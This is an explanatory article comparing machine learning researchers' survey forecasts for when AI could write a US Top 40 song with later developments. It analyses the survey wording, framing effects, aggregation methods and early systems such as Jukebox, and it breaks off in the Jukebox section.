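# Expert forecasts of AI writing a Top 40 hit compared with what happened

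## What exactly were researchers asked about a Top 40 song?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to compose a song "that is good enough to reach the US Top 40." AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* adds a condition: "The system should output the complete song as an audio file." The dates researchers gave are within a few years of the present, close enough to compare with events, which is unusual for expert predictions about AI. The comparison is difficult, however, because a song can be good enough for the chart and never appear on it.

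The item, here called the Top 40 milestone, is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, runs the survey series with outside co-authors. The survey lists the item beside the Taylor Swift milestone, which requires a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new song by a particular artist, with Swift as the example. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* treats the two as a pair, and they are easy to confuse. Unlike the Taylor Swift milestone, the Top 40 milestone doesn't require imitating an artist or specify who judges the song.

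### The surveys and the people who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) explains that the organisers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) in 2023.

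| Survey | When | Venues | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June–August | 2 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October | 6 | 18,459 (working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |

To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each respondent four tasks at random from a list of 32 (39 in 2023). As a result, only 38 people answered the Top 40 question in 2016, about one in nine of those who took part. In 2023 each task drew around 250 estimates, so the later forecast is much better supported.

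The change of venues between 2022 and 2023 could by itself have moved the Top 40 forecast, but it probably did not move it much. When the authors split the 2023 sample into people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had not, the two groups' 50% dates were less than half a year apart.

All of the respondents qualified by publishing AI research, not by knowing about hit songs or the record business. In a 2023 check, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters a little because the question depends on what the richest labs can do, and many of those labs are companies. The authors looked for participation bias and found none that would greatly change the results.

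Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also asked about a Top 40 hit song in a 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their survey drew on the same two conferences but is not part of the ESPAI series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the team reworded or altered many questions, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 results.

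### "Feasible" and "good enough"

Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that at least one of the "best resourced labs" could build a system to do it in less than a year if the lab chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The definition is the same in the 2016 printout, the AI Impacts questionnaire for 2022 and the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The song item did not change either, so wording does not explain any movement in the forecast.

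The definition sets a lower bar than a casual reader might assume, because neither a product nor a song has to exist. The milestone is met if a lab with a large budget could have built the system within a year, even if it spent the money on chatbots instead. Release dates therefore tend to fall later than the date the task became feasible. If a company releases a system in June that clearly makes songs of the required standard, the task was feasible by June at the latest, and if the work took less than a year, it was already feasible on the day the work began. The delay can be up to a year or so even when a lab starts as soon as the task is feasible, and longer when no lab does.

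Then there is "good enough to reach". The phrase describes a standard that the song has to meet. It does not require anyone to release the song, promote it or get it onto a playlist. So there are two ways to judge whether the milestone has arrived:

- On the capability reading, it arrives when AI can make a song of Top 40 standard.
- On the chart reading, it arrives when an AI-made song has in fact entered the Top 40.

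The survey's text fairly clearly supports the capability reading. Respondents who followed the instructions were forecasting what a lab could do, without accounting for how labels, radio stations and streaming services would behave. Scoring those forecasts purely by the chart would judge respondents on a claim they didn't make.

The chart reading remains in use because a chart position, unlike a song being "good enough", is public and has a date. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the think tank Rethink Priorities, had this difficulty across the whole list of tasks. He pointed out that anything that has happened must have been feasible, but that a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. He counted a milestone as met only if a lab had achieved it and said so publicly, and he accepted that this probably made his count too low. He also thought that questions about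 what had happened would be easier to score than questions about what was feasible.

His point implies that an AI-made song in the Top 40 would be strong evidence that AI can write songs good enough to chart, at least if it did most of the work. The absence of such a song is much weaker evidence that AI can't, because it may mean either that the songs aren't good enough or that nobody with a marketing budget has promoted one.

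### Two framings and three numbers

For each task, each respondent gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The organisers randomly assigned each respondent to one of two methods for collecting the pairs.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the probabilities are given and the respondent supplies the years. How many years until there is a small chance (10%) that the task is feasible? An even chance (50%)? A high chance (90%)? In the fixed-years framing, the years are given and the respondent supplies the probabilities: how likely is it that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 years in its description of the method. The questionnaire has 20, and so do the published results.)

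The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions are logically the same question. Someone who believes that AI has an even chance of writing a hit within ten years should answer "50%" when given the number of years and "10 years" when given the probability. But people who get the fixed-years version tend to give later forecasts, sometimes much later. In the 2023 estimates of when machines would outperform humans at every task, the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance at 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group at 17. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that the forecasting literature gives no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged over both.

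### How the answers become one forecast

Half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so averaging across the framings takes an extra step. In all three surveys, each person's answers were first turned into a curve.

For each respondent, the analysts fitted a curve to the three points to show the probability that the task is feasible by each future year. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. It comes from a standard family, the gamma distribution, and has two adjustable parameters, which set how soon it rises and how steeply. The analysts then averaged all the curves year by year, regardless of which framing each person saw. The result is the aggregate forecast, and people usually quote the year in which it crosses 50% as the survey's prediction.

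That year is when the average of the researchers' probability curves crosses 50%, which is different from the median respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers think a task will reach even odds in 8, 10 and 40 years. The median answer is 10. But by year 10 their probabilities might be 67%, 50% and 1%, which average about 39%. By year 12 they might be 80%, 64% and 3%, which average 49%, so the mean curve crosses 50% a little after year 12. The third researcher's exact date hardly matters (60 years would give nearly the same result), but having one firm sceptic among three people lowers the average and makes the date later. In a group with a few strong optimists, the date can be earlier than the median answer.

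In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for the Top 40 milestone reached 50% at 11.4 years. The median answer to the question that asked directly for the 50% point was 10 years. The 2017 paper confusingly labels the 11.4-year figure "median", but AI Impacts later explained that it is the point where the averaged distribution reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data on human-level AI and on four occupations. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but generally not three, and he found that some of the fits were poor. The worst fits always missed the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point, and using more flexible curves barely changed the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made a larger difference. It gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, so the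 overall forecast looked more confident. Adamczewski was quite unsure whether the mean or the median is better. He did not analyse the song item, but there too the 50% year is more robust than the 10% and 90% years, and a difference of a year or so between two published figures may come only from how they were calculated.

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't directly represent the view that AI will never write a hit. In 2023 the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, which keeps these respondents in the average with a probability of practically zero for any year of interest.

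### Which chart?

None of the questionnaires names a chart. In ordinary speech, "Top 40" usually means the first 40 places on the Hot 100, the main US songs chart, so that is the sensible default. The trade magazine Billboard has published the Hot 100 every week since 1958. It combines streams, radio airplay and sales within the United States, and a stream by a paying subscriber counts for more than a free one.

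"Top 40" is also the name of a radio format, in which stations play current pop hits in heavy rotation. Billboard compiles a separate 40-place chart, Pop Airplay, from what those stations play, and *American Top 40* is a syndicated countdown show. The choice of chart could decide a close case, because a song can enter the Hot 100 on streams alone but can't reach a radio chart unless station programmers choose to play it. Billboard also publishes dozens of charts for single genres or for downloads only, and a song can top some of them with a small number of buyers. A number one on such a chart would not be a US Top 40 hit in any normal sense.

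Any Top 40 chart measures how much people played, heard and bought a song in a given week. The survey item uses that measure of popularity to describe a level of quality.

### What the wording leaves open

The largest gap in the song item is that it doesn't explicitly say how much human help is allowed, though other parts of the same surveys do. Their definition of human-level AI refers to "unaided machines", the mathematics item requires a system to prove theorems "autonomously", and most of the tasks added in 2023 include the phrase "without more input from humans". For the song, a person might type one line and accept the first result, or generate five hundred songs, keep the best one, rewrite the chorus and have an engineer mix it. The requirement that the system output the complete song seems to rule out heavy editing afterwards, but not picking one song from five hundred, which may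 be most of the skill in making a hit.

Singing is a related problem. If the system must deliver the whole song as audio, it has to produce the vocals, and a human star recording an AI-written tune would not count. But the item doesn't cover cases where a person sings a rough take that software turns into another voice, or writes the lyrics and leaves the rest to the machine, so two researchers could reasonably have pictured different things.

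The Top 40 question also doesn't specify whether listeners would know that AI made the song. The Taylor Swift milestone implies a blind test, but listeners to a Top 40 song may learn from the news that a machine made it. Some will avoid the song for that reason, while others will play it out of interest in how it was made. Respondents who imagined an anonymous release were therefore forecasting a different, and probably easier, achievement than those who imagined a song labeled "made by AI".

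Two smaller gaps in the wording affect the date. The mathematics item requires a system to prove theorems "routinely", but a single good song might satisfy the Top 40 item, even if the system also produced a thousand bad ones. The mathematics item also refers to what journals would publish "today", while the song item doesn't specify which year's chart counts. Pop taste changes, so the choice of year could make the task easier or harder for AI.

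## What did researchers forecast in 2016?

In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 hit by 2026 or by 2036, depending on which version of the question they received. The aggregate forecast, which combines the two versions, reaches 50% in late 2027. The table compares these figures with those for the Taylor Swift milestone. The medians come from AI Impacts, and the aggregate years come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues.

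| | Top 40 milestone | Taylor Swift milestone |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed-years framing (median probability)* | | |
| Within 10 years (2026) | 27.5% | 60% |
| Within 20 years (2036) | 50% | 75% |
| Within 50 years (2066) | 90% | 99% |
| *Fixed-probabilities framing (median years)* | | |
| 10% chance | 5 (2021) | 5 (2021) |
| 50% chance | 10 (2026) | 10 (2026) |
| 90% chance | 20 (2036) | 20 (2036) |
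| *Both framings* | | |
| Aggregate forecast reaches 50% | 11.4 years (late 2027) | 10.8 years (early 2027) |
| Respondents | 38 | 41 |

The paper also has a timeline chart, where each milestone has a bar that runs from the year the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. The paper doesn't print the years at the ends of the bars.

Researchers thought writing a hit song was harder than most of the other tasks. Of the 32 tasks, 22 had an earlier aggregate date and nine a later one. The closest comparison is writing a novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list, which had an aggregate date 33 years away, about two decades later than the hit song.

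The 38 respondents were split between the framings, so each Top 40 median comes from roughly 19 answers. With a group that small, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. The 27.5% figure is probably the midpoint between two round answers, such as 25% and 30%.

### 2026 or 2036?

AI Impacts used the later date in the headline of its September 2017 page on music, reporting that most machine learning researchers expected AI to make "top quality music by 2036." This summary is cautious, because the median probability for the Top 40 milestone by 2036 was 50% in one framing and 90% in the other.

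Further down, the page describes both song milestones as "likely to be reached in ten years." That fits the Taylor Swift milestone, which had a median of 60% at ten years in the fixed-years framing, but not the Top 40 milestone, which had 27.5%. Two weeks later, Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, listed "the near-obsoletion of musicians" among the developments forecast soon, next to a timeline that used the earlier of the two framings. A reader could therefore get dates ten years apart from pieces the same organisation published in the same month.

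Both dates accurately reflect what a group of researchers answered, but anyone who quotes only one is also choosing how to frame the forecast, perhaps without knowing it.

### How much did the framing matter elsewhere?

The Top 40 question was part of a wider pattern. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, described the fixed-years forecasts as "consistently" later, and the team had seen the same difference in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. For human-level AI, the median respondent who supplied years gave 40 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 30% chance within 40 years.

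Grace and colleagues also ran a regression on the human-level AI forecasts, controlling for respondents' gender, seniority, citations and region. The fixed-probabilities framing was associated with dates about 29% closer if the coefficient is read at face value, but this conversion is approximate because they standardised the inputs. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

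According to Grace, the median respondent considered 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not to be achieved by AI within ten years in one framing, but only 16 in the other. Both counts include tasks with a median answer of exactly 50% or ten years. Without those ties, the counts are 13 and 7.

Levermore disputed the word "consistently." He sampled ten tasks and found that the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two, including the Taylor Swift milestone. He seems to have put speech transcription in the wrong group. Its fixed-years median was 65% at ten years, so the fixed-years framing gave an earlier forecast for that task.

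In the published medians for the fixed-probabilities framing, 15 of the 32 tasks reach even odds at exactly ten years. If the framing had made no difference, the other group's medians for those tasks would all have been about 50% at ten years. Five were exactly 50%, seven were lower and three were higher. The Top 40 milestone's median, 27.5%, was the third-lowest of the 15, so its framing effect is among the larger ones.

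The gap between the two framings is more consistent at longer horizons. Eight tasks have a 90% chance at exactly 20 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, and for seven of them the fixed-years median at 20 years is below 90%. The Taylor Swift milestone is one of the seven, but its fixed-years forecast is higher at ten years (60% against 50%) and lower only at 20 (75% against 90%). So the fixed-years forecast for that task is more spread out rather than simply later, since people who supplied years put a 90% chance only ten years after a 50% chance.

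### What probability did they give to early 2024?

If an event happens before or after the 50% year, judging the forecast also requires knowing what probability researchers gave to a particular date. Early 2024 is a useful date because the first widely used full-song generators (systems that turn a text prompt into finished audio with vocals) appeared around then. That was about 7.6 years after the survey, an interval researchers weren't asked about, so the probability has to come from a fitted curve.

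The gamma curve's two parameters are its shape and its scale, and multiplying them gives the average waiting time. For the fixed-probabilities medians of 5, 10 and 20 years, a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.7 years fit roughly. With a shape of 3, the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years has a simple formula:

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), where x = *t* / 3.7

For early 2024, x is 7.6 / 3.7, or about 2.05. Then e^(−x) is about 0.128 and the bracket is about 5.16. Their product is about 0.66, and subtracting it from 1 gives a probability of about 34%.

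A flatter curve, with a shape of 1.4 and a scale of 18 years, comes close to the fixed-years medians of 27.5%, 50% and 90%. It implies an average wait of 25 years instead of 11, and a probability of about 19% by early 2024. The last column of the next table averages the two curves.

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 11% | 13% |
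| 7.6 (early 2024) | 34% | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 91% | 51% | 71% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 88% | 94% |

The 2016 answers imply roughly a one-in-four chance that AI would be able to write a Top 40 song by early 2024. The 26% figure is not precise to the percentage point. The first curve is too high at five years, giving 15% when the median respondent gave 10%. A closer fit gives about 30% for early 2024, which lowers the average to about 25%.

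The averaged curve passes 25% in late 2023 and 75% around 2038, so half of the probability lies outside that 15-year window. These dates are rough approximations of the ends of the bar in the paper's chart.

This calculation averages two curves fitted to medians, not the 38 individual curves behind the published aggregate. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 12.7 years, compared with 11.4 years for the published aggregate. At 11.4 years it is at about 45%, so some respondents must have been considerably more optimistic than the medians suggest. The full aggregate for early 2024 was therefore probably a little above 25%, though likely still well below 50%.

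### Was imitating Taylor Swift easier?

In the fixed-years framing, researchers gave the Taylor Swift milestone a 60% chance of happening within ten years, but gave the Top 40 milestone only 27.5%. This order is strange, because an AI song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new Taylor Swift song is presumably good enough for the Top 40. The Top 40 milestone should therefore be at least as likely by any given date.

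Individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent, because each was asked about four tasks and only about one in 80 would have been asked about both songs. There are also reasons to think imitation is easier. A system that copies one artist has a clear target and a catalogue to learn from, while a system writing an original hit has to win listeners without borrowing a famous style. Some respondents may also have pictured a different artist, one who is easier to copy or never has hits. Others may have taken the Top 40 question to mean that the song must actually chart, and judged this less likely because a machine would struggle to get promoted.

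But chance probably explains much of the gap, since each of these medians comes from about 20 people. The aggregate forecasts, which use every answer from both framings, are only 0.6 years apart (10.8 and 11.4). If researchers had really thought a Taylor Swift imitation was twice as likely by 2026, the aggregates should differ by more than that. The 2016 data don't support a firm claim about which of the two songs researchers expected first.

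### Why did both songs get 5, 10 and 20 years?

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the two song milestones have identical medians. So do four other tasks, which have little to do with music or with each other:

- building a 3D model of a scene from a short video
- transcribing speech in a noisy room
- beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world

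Another seven tasks have medians of 5, 10 and 15 years, so 13 of the 32 tasks have one of two nearly identical sets of medians.

Researchers forecast ten years for both a pop song and a running robot, probably because many of them used "ten years" to mean something like "not soon, but within my career", rather than because they studied each task separately. They then probably halved that number for the small chance and doubled it for the high one. The AI Impacts questionnaire encouraged quick answers by asking for "current best guesses", estimating that the whole survey would take 12 minutes, and putting the tasks in the fifth of seven parts.

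A person who is unsure by a factor of two has no reason to write 11 instead of 10, so rounding alone doesn't show ignorance. Medians also make the answers look more uniform than they were. If most people choose from 5, 10 and 20, the median will often be 10 even when the groups disagree in other ways. Respondents did move away from the default when a task seemed clearly harder or easier. The medians were 10, 30 and 50 years for the bestselling book, and 1, 3 and 5.5 years for winning the World Series of Poker.

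The fixed-years answers are better evidence that researchers could tell these tasks apart. For the six tasks with medians of 5, 10 and 20 years, the fixed-years group's median probabilities at 10 years ranged from 20% (the virtual world's physics) to 65% (transcribing speech). Percentages allow finer distinctions than a choice between 5, 10 and 20 years, but with about 20 people per task, some of that spread is noise too.

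Grace concluded from the framing effect that the guesses were "not super reliable" but better than nothing, and the round numbers also suggest that they were rough. For the Top 40 milestone, "10 years" is best read as about a decade, which could mean perhaps seven to 15 years.

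## How did the forecast change after 2016?

The forecast date hardly changed. The aggregate forecast for the Top 40 milestone was late 2027 in the 2016 survey and about 2028 or 2029 in the 2023 survey. Researchers gave shorter waits in the later surveys, but the wait shrank by only about six years over the seven years from 2016 to 2023.

| Survey | Median wait for a 50% chance (fixed-probabilities framing) | Median probability (fixed-years framing) | Aggregate forecast reaches 50% |
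|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 years (2026) | 27.5% by 2026, 50% by 2036 | 11.4 years (late 2027) |
| 2019 | 5.5 years (early 2025) | 15% by late 2024, 60% by late 2029 | 8.2 years (start of 2028) |
| 2022 | about 5 years (2027) | – | 7 or 8 years (about 2030), estimated |
| 2023 | – | – | about 5 years (2028 or 2029), estimated |

The 2019 row comes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and the others from the ESPAI. The aggregate dates for 2022 and 2023 are estimates because Grace and colleagues plotted them on a chart without printing the exact dates.

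### A harder question in 2019

Zhang and colleagues got usable answers about the Top 40 song from 25 researchers, most of them in autumn 2019. They left out the Taylor Swift milestone. They wanted forecasts that anyone could later check, so they changed the wording from a song "good enough to reach" the Top 40 to a song that "reaches" it, and asked when this would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. A song that was good enough but never released would therefore count under the 2016 wording but not under the 2019 wording.

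Researchers were asked in 2016 when AI would be able to make a song that could chart, and in 2019 when an AI song would actually chart, which can't happen sooner. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if the forecast date still moved earlier, researchers must have changed their minds, whereas a later date might only reflect an expected delay between AI being able to make such a song and one charting.

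The median forecasts were earlier in the second survey than in 2016, but only 14 people answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, so the difference may be due to chance. Their median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2, 5.5 and 12.5 years, compared with 5, 10 and 20 in 2016. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 5.5-year median runs from about 3 to 20 years, which includes the 2016 figure of 10. The most sceptical quarter of respondents put a 50% chance at least 20 years away in both surveys, which meant 2036 or later in the first and 2039 or later in the second. The mean wait rose from 15.8 years to 18.6, partly because one person answered 100 years.

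In the fixed-years framing, the median probability of a hit within ten years rose from 27.5% to 60%. Part of that rise probably comes from another change to the question. The 2016 survey asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and the 2019 survey asked about 1, 5 and 10. Ten years looks more distant as the longest option than as the shortest. Results for the other tasks support this explanation. Eighteen tasks appeared in both surveys, and the median probability at ten years rose for at least 17 of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, where both surveys asked about the same percentages, the median wait for a 50% chance got shorter for only 11 tasks and longer for six. For folding laundry, the ten-year probability rose from 55% to 80% even though the median wait nearly doubled, from 5.5 years to 10.

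The 2019 group also looks somewhat less optimistic once the answers are converted to dates. A straight line between its 15% for late 2024 and 60% for late 2029 gives about 30% for mid-2026, close to the 2016 group's 27.5%. The two groups disagreed mainly about later years. The line for the 2019 group reaches 50% in 2028, while the 2016 group didn't reach 50% until 2036.

### Two ways of averaging the same answers

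Zhang and colleagues named the Top 40 song among the tasks on which researchers seemed to have become more optimistic. That conclusion depends on how they combined the answers. They used a new method for their main results and printed the results of the 2016 method as a check:

| Method and survey | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, 2016 answers | 2031.7 | 2038.9 | 2048.1 |
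| New method, 2019 answers | 2026.9 | 2031.2 | 2037.0 |
| 2016 method, 2016 answers | 2020.7 | 2027.9 | 2043.2 |
| 2016 method, 2019 answers | 2023.0 | 2028.0 | 2042.2 |

With the new method the hit song comes almost eight years closer. With the old one it doesn't move.

The 2016 method averages the respondents' gamma curves. The new method takes the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents, then draws a single curve from the two. A few extreme respondents therefore can't move the result far, and the team cited evidence that this method produces more accurate forecasts.

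The disadvantage is that the two medians can come from different people, so the combined curve may not match anyone's forecast. For example, if three researchers' curves have shapes of 1, 3 and 5 and scales of 6, 2 and 4 years, their average waits (shape times scale) are 6, 6 and 20 years. The combined curve uses the median shape of 3 and the median scale of 4 years, so its average wait is 12 years, twice what two of the three researchers expect.

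Something like this seems to have happened with the 2016 answers about the hit song. The new method's date of 2038.9 is more than 22 years after the survey, yet the median respondent reached even odds at 10 years in one framing and at 20 in the other. The older method is more believable for this task. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also used it, so only the older method allows a comparison across the whole period.

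The choice of method also affects the forecasts for many of the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that forecasts for 13 of the 18 shared tasks had moved earlier, but in their table for the 2016 method, only seven had.

Even the eight-year shift could easily be due to chance. When the team repeatedly shuffled respondents between the two surveys at random, a gap at least as large appeared about 59% of the time for the Top 40 song.

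The forecast may still have moved slightly earlier. The 2019 respondents gave the same date, the start of 2028, for a harder event. If they expected a year or two to pass between the first AI song of hit quality and the first AI hit, they must have expected the song of hit quality by 2026 or 2027. This inference holds only if they noticed the new wording, and people answering quickly may not have.

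### The people who answered twice

To avoid comparing different samples, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and asked them about the same tasks as before. Forty-one gave usable forecasts about tasks, but only five of those had been asked about the Top 40 song.

Four of the five were asked the question in the fixed-probabilities framing. In 2016, they gave a median of 15 years until AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 hit. In 2019, their median was 12.5 years, which moved the forecast date from 2031 to 2032. Their answers also varied less, ranging from 7 to 15 years compared with 6 to 35 in 2016.

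The fifth researcher was the only one in the fixed-years framing. In 2016 they gave a 20% chance by 2026, but in 2019 they gave 5% by late 2024 and 10% by late 2029. They may have become more sceptical about AI music, or noticed that the song now had to chart and doubted that the public would accept it, but one person's answers aren't enough to tell.

The five returning respondents provide a useful check on the averaging methods. With the new method, their combined date moves from 2026.9 to 2032.3, so they appear to have become five years more pessimistic while the fresh sample became eight years more optimistic. With the 2016 method, their date moves only from 2032.4 to 2032.7. The simplest explanation is that neither group changed its mind much and the new method magnified noise in both.

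### Where did the 2022 and 2023 forecasts land?

The 2022 ESPAI repeated the original wording. The exact 50% date for the hit song is hard to determine from its data, but other results in the paper narrow the range considerably.

Grace and colleagues charted the 39 tasks of the 2023 survey in order of their 50% dates. The Top 40 song ranks 20th. Downloading and fine-tuning an open-source language model ranks 18th, with at least a 50% chance by 2028. AI Impacts puts the 26th task, writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, at about 2030. The song's 50% date should therefore be about 2028 or 2029.

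A second chart, which ranks tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates moved between the two surveys, allows a rough estimate of the 2022 forecast. The hit song had the ninth or tenth largest shift of the 32 tasks in both surveys. The average shift was one year, and a few tasks near the top, such as the best-seller, moved much more. If the song moved one or two years earlier, its 2022 forecast would be about 2030.

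After a quick look at the spreadsheet of raw answers from 2022, a commenter on an online forum thought the median forecast for the song had fallen from 10 years away to about 5. That would move the forecast date only from 2026 to about 2027. The estimate is rough and could be off by a year or more.

Public discussion sometimes still uses the first survey's forecasts instead of later ones. For example, a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2026 as the forecast for both songs, which is 2016 plus that survey's ten-year median.

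### Did researchers change their minds between 2022 and 2023?

The first of the two surveys was run before ChatGPT launched, and the second after. Between them, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, and forecasts for 21 of the 32 shared tasks moved earlier. The hit song was one of the 21, but its shift can't be distinguished from noise.

Grace and colleagues checked each task with Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after discarding a share of the highest and lowest answers in each, so a single answer of a thousand years can't determine the result. They ran it only on answers to the fixed-probabilities framing, using the number of years until respondents expected a 50% chance.

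| Milestone | Shorter in 2023 by | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 2.64 years | −1.24 to 6.52 | 0.165 |
| Taylor Swift song | 2.38 years | −0.45 to 5.22 | 0.096 |
| Best-selling fiction | 6.06 years | 2.42 to 9.70 | 0.004 |

For the Top 40 song, the data are compatible with any change from the forecast moving six and a half years closer to it moving a year further away. The test would have missed any shift smaller than about four years. The main limitation is the 2022 survey, in which probably only about 40 people answered this question in this framing.

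The 2.64 years may also overstate how much researchers changed their minds. The paper describes the same test, applied to human-level AI, as a comparison of "predicted time until a 50% chance", which suggests that the figures count years from each survey. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so a researcher who expected a hit in mid-2030 would have answered "8 years" in 2022 and a little under 7 in 2023 without changing their mind. Subtracting those 15 months leaves a shift of about 1.4 years.

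The results for the other tasks fit this reading. The wait got shorter for 27 of the 32 tasks, but it shortened by more than 15 months for only 19, close to the 21 tasks whose aggregate dates moved earlier.

Seven of the 32 tasks have a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce one or two. None of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for running 32 tests. So there is decent evidence that researchers became more optimistic about many tasks between 2022 and 2023, but no good evidence that they did about the hit song in particular.

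### Later than in 2016?

Another result in the same paper seems to point the other way. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and found that three had moved earlier and 15 had moved later.

The forecasts for some of these tasks could only move later. The organisers kept every task on the list, even those AI could already do, and any wait a respondent gave put the date after the survey. In the clearest case, the 2016 aggregate forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was early 2020, and an AI system called Pluribus beat top players in 2019. The 2023 survey still included the task, so its new forecast had to be later than early 2020. The 2016 forecast dates for at least three other tasks, Angry Birds, StarCraft and folding laundry, had also passed by October 2023.

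The Top 40 song is different because its 2016 date of late 2027 was still in the future. It probably still belongs with the 15, because only three tasks moved earlier and the song's estimated date is a little later than it was in 2016. If the comparison included them, two of those three were the best-seller, which moved from 2049 to about 2030, and winning the Putnam mathematics competition, which moved from 2050 to 2033 or sooner.

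The difference is only about a year, and the 2016 figure comes from 38 people, so it doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI music. They hadn't become clearly more optimistic either, although the forecast for best-selling fiction moved almost two decades closer over the same seven years.

### Which song did researchers expect first?

The 2016 dates for the two songs were too close to settle this, but the results of the much larger 2023 survey are clearer. The Taylor Swift song had the 11th-earliest date, nine places before the Top 40 song. AI Impacts reported that respondents expected the Taylor Swift song to be feasible within five years.

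Chance could plausibly explain this odd order in 2016, but it is a less convincing explanation with samples this large. Respondents probably saw imitation as easier, or assumed that the Top 40 song had to chart.

### The 2025 expert panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, published results from an expert panel on AI called LEAP. The panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can make a three-minute song that people would "blindly judge to be of equal quality" to a 2025 release from a major record label.

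Matching a major-label song is easier than writing a Top 40 hit, since most major-label songs never get near the Top 40. But the scenarios count an ability only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more to run than that person's pay for the same time. A system that produces one good song in five hundred might therefore satisfy the ESPAI item but not this standard. In the blind comparison, listeners also wouldn't know that AI had made the song, whereas the ESPAI didn't specify whether they would.

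Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. They didn't estimate when AI would make such a song, or how likely it was. On average, they expected 28% to choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute first presented these shares as probabilities and changed the wording after critics pointed out that they weren't.

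The 28% applies to the whole slow scenario, which covers software, household robots, customer service and holiday planning as well as the song. It therefore can't be read as the chance of AI matching a major-label song by 2030, nor can the other 72% be read as the chance of it doing better. Someone who was sure about the song but doubtful about robots might choose the slow scenario, and so might someone with the opposite view. Critics also objected that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that anyone who expected less had no other option.

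The scenario is better evidence of what its writers thought. They treated an AI song of major-label quality as something to expect by 2030 even if progress was slow. Some panelists went further and thought the slow scenario had already happened, according to one of the report's authors.

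## When did AI become able to make a song of Top 40 standard?

AI probably became able to make a song of Top 40 standard in 2024 or 2025. In 2020, the leading system could produce several minutes of singing with accompaniment, but the sound was noisy and the choruses didn't repeat. By spring 2024, anyone could type a request into a website and get a finished song, and listeners in a large blind test preferred clips from these generators to human music. The exact year is uncertain because such tests have mostly used obscure human songs, not hits.

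### What could AI do in 2016?

When the first survey went out in mid-2016, most music programs produced a score or a piano roll, which lists the pitch, timing and loudness of each note, rather than sound. People then had to arrange, play and sing the music. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach back to 1957. Other programs could sing an existing melody by joining short recordings of a real voice, but no single system did all of these jobs.

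The alternative is to generate the sound wave itself, which can in principle produce any voice or instrument but is much harder. WaveNet, an influential neural network that did this, came out in September 2016, a few months after the survey closed. Early systems of this kind produced piano pieces without singing. Respondents were therefore forecasting finished songs before a convincing method for making them existed.

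Programs that wrote notes kept improving too. OpenAI's MuseNet (2019) could write four-minute pieces for ten instruments in styles from Mozart to the Beatles, but its output still had no vocals.

### How did Jukebox make a song?

OpenAI released Jukebox in 2020. It generated whole recordings, including vocals, and its developers published the method in detail, so it is the best documented early example of this approach to making finished songs.

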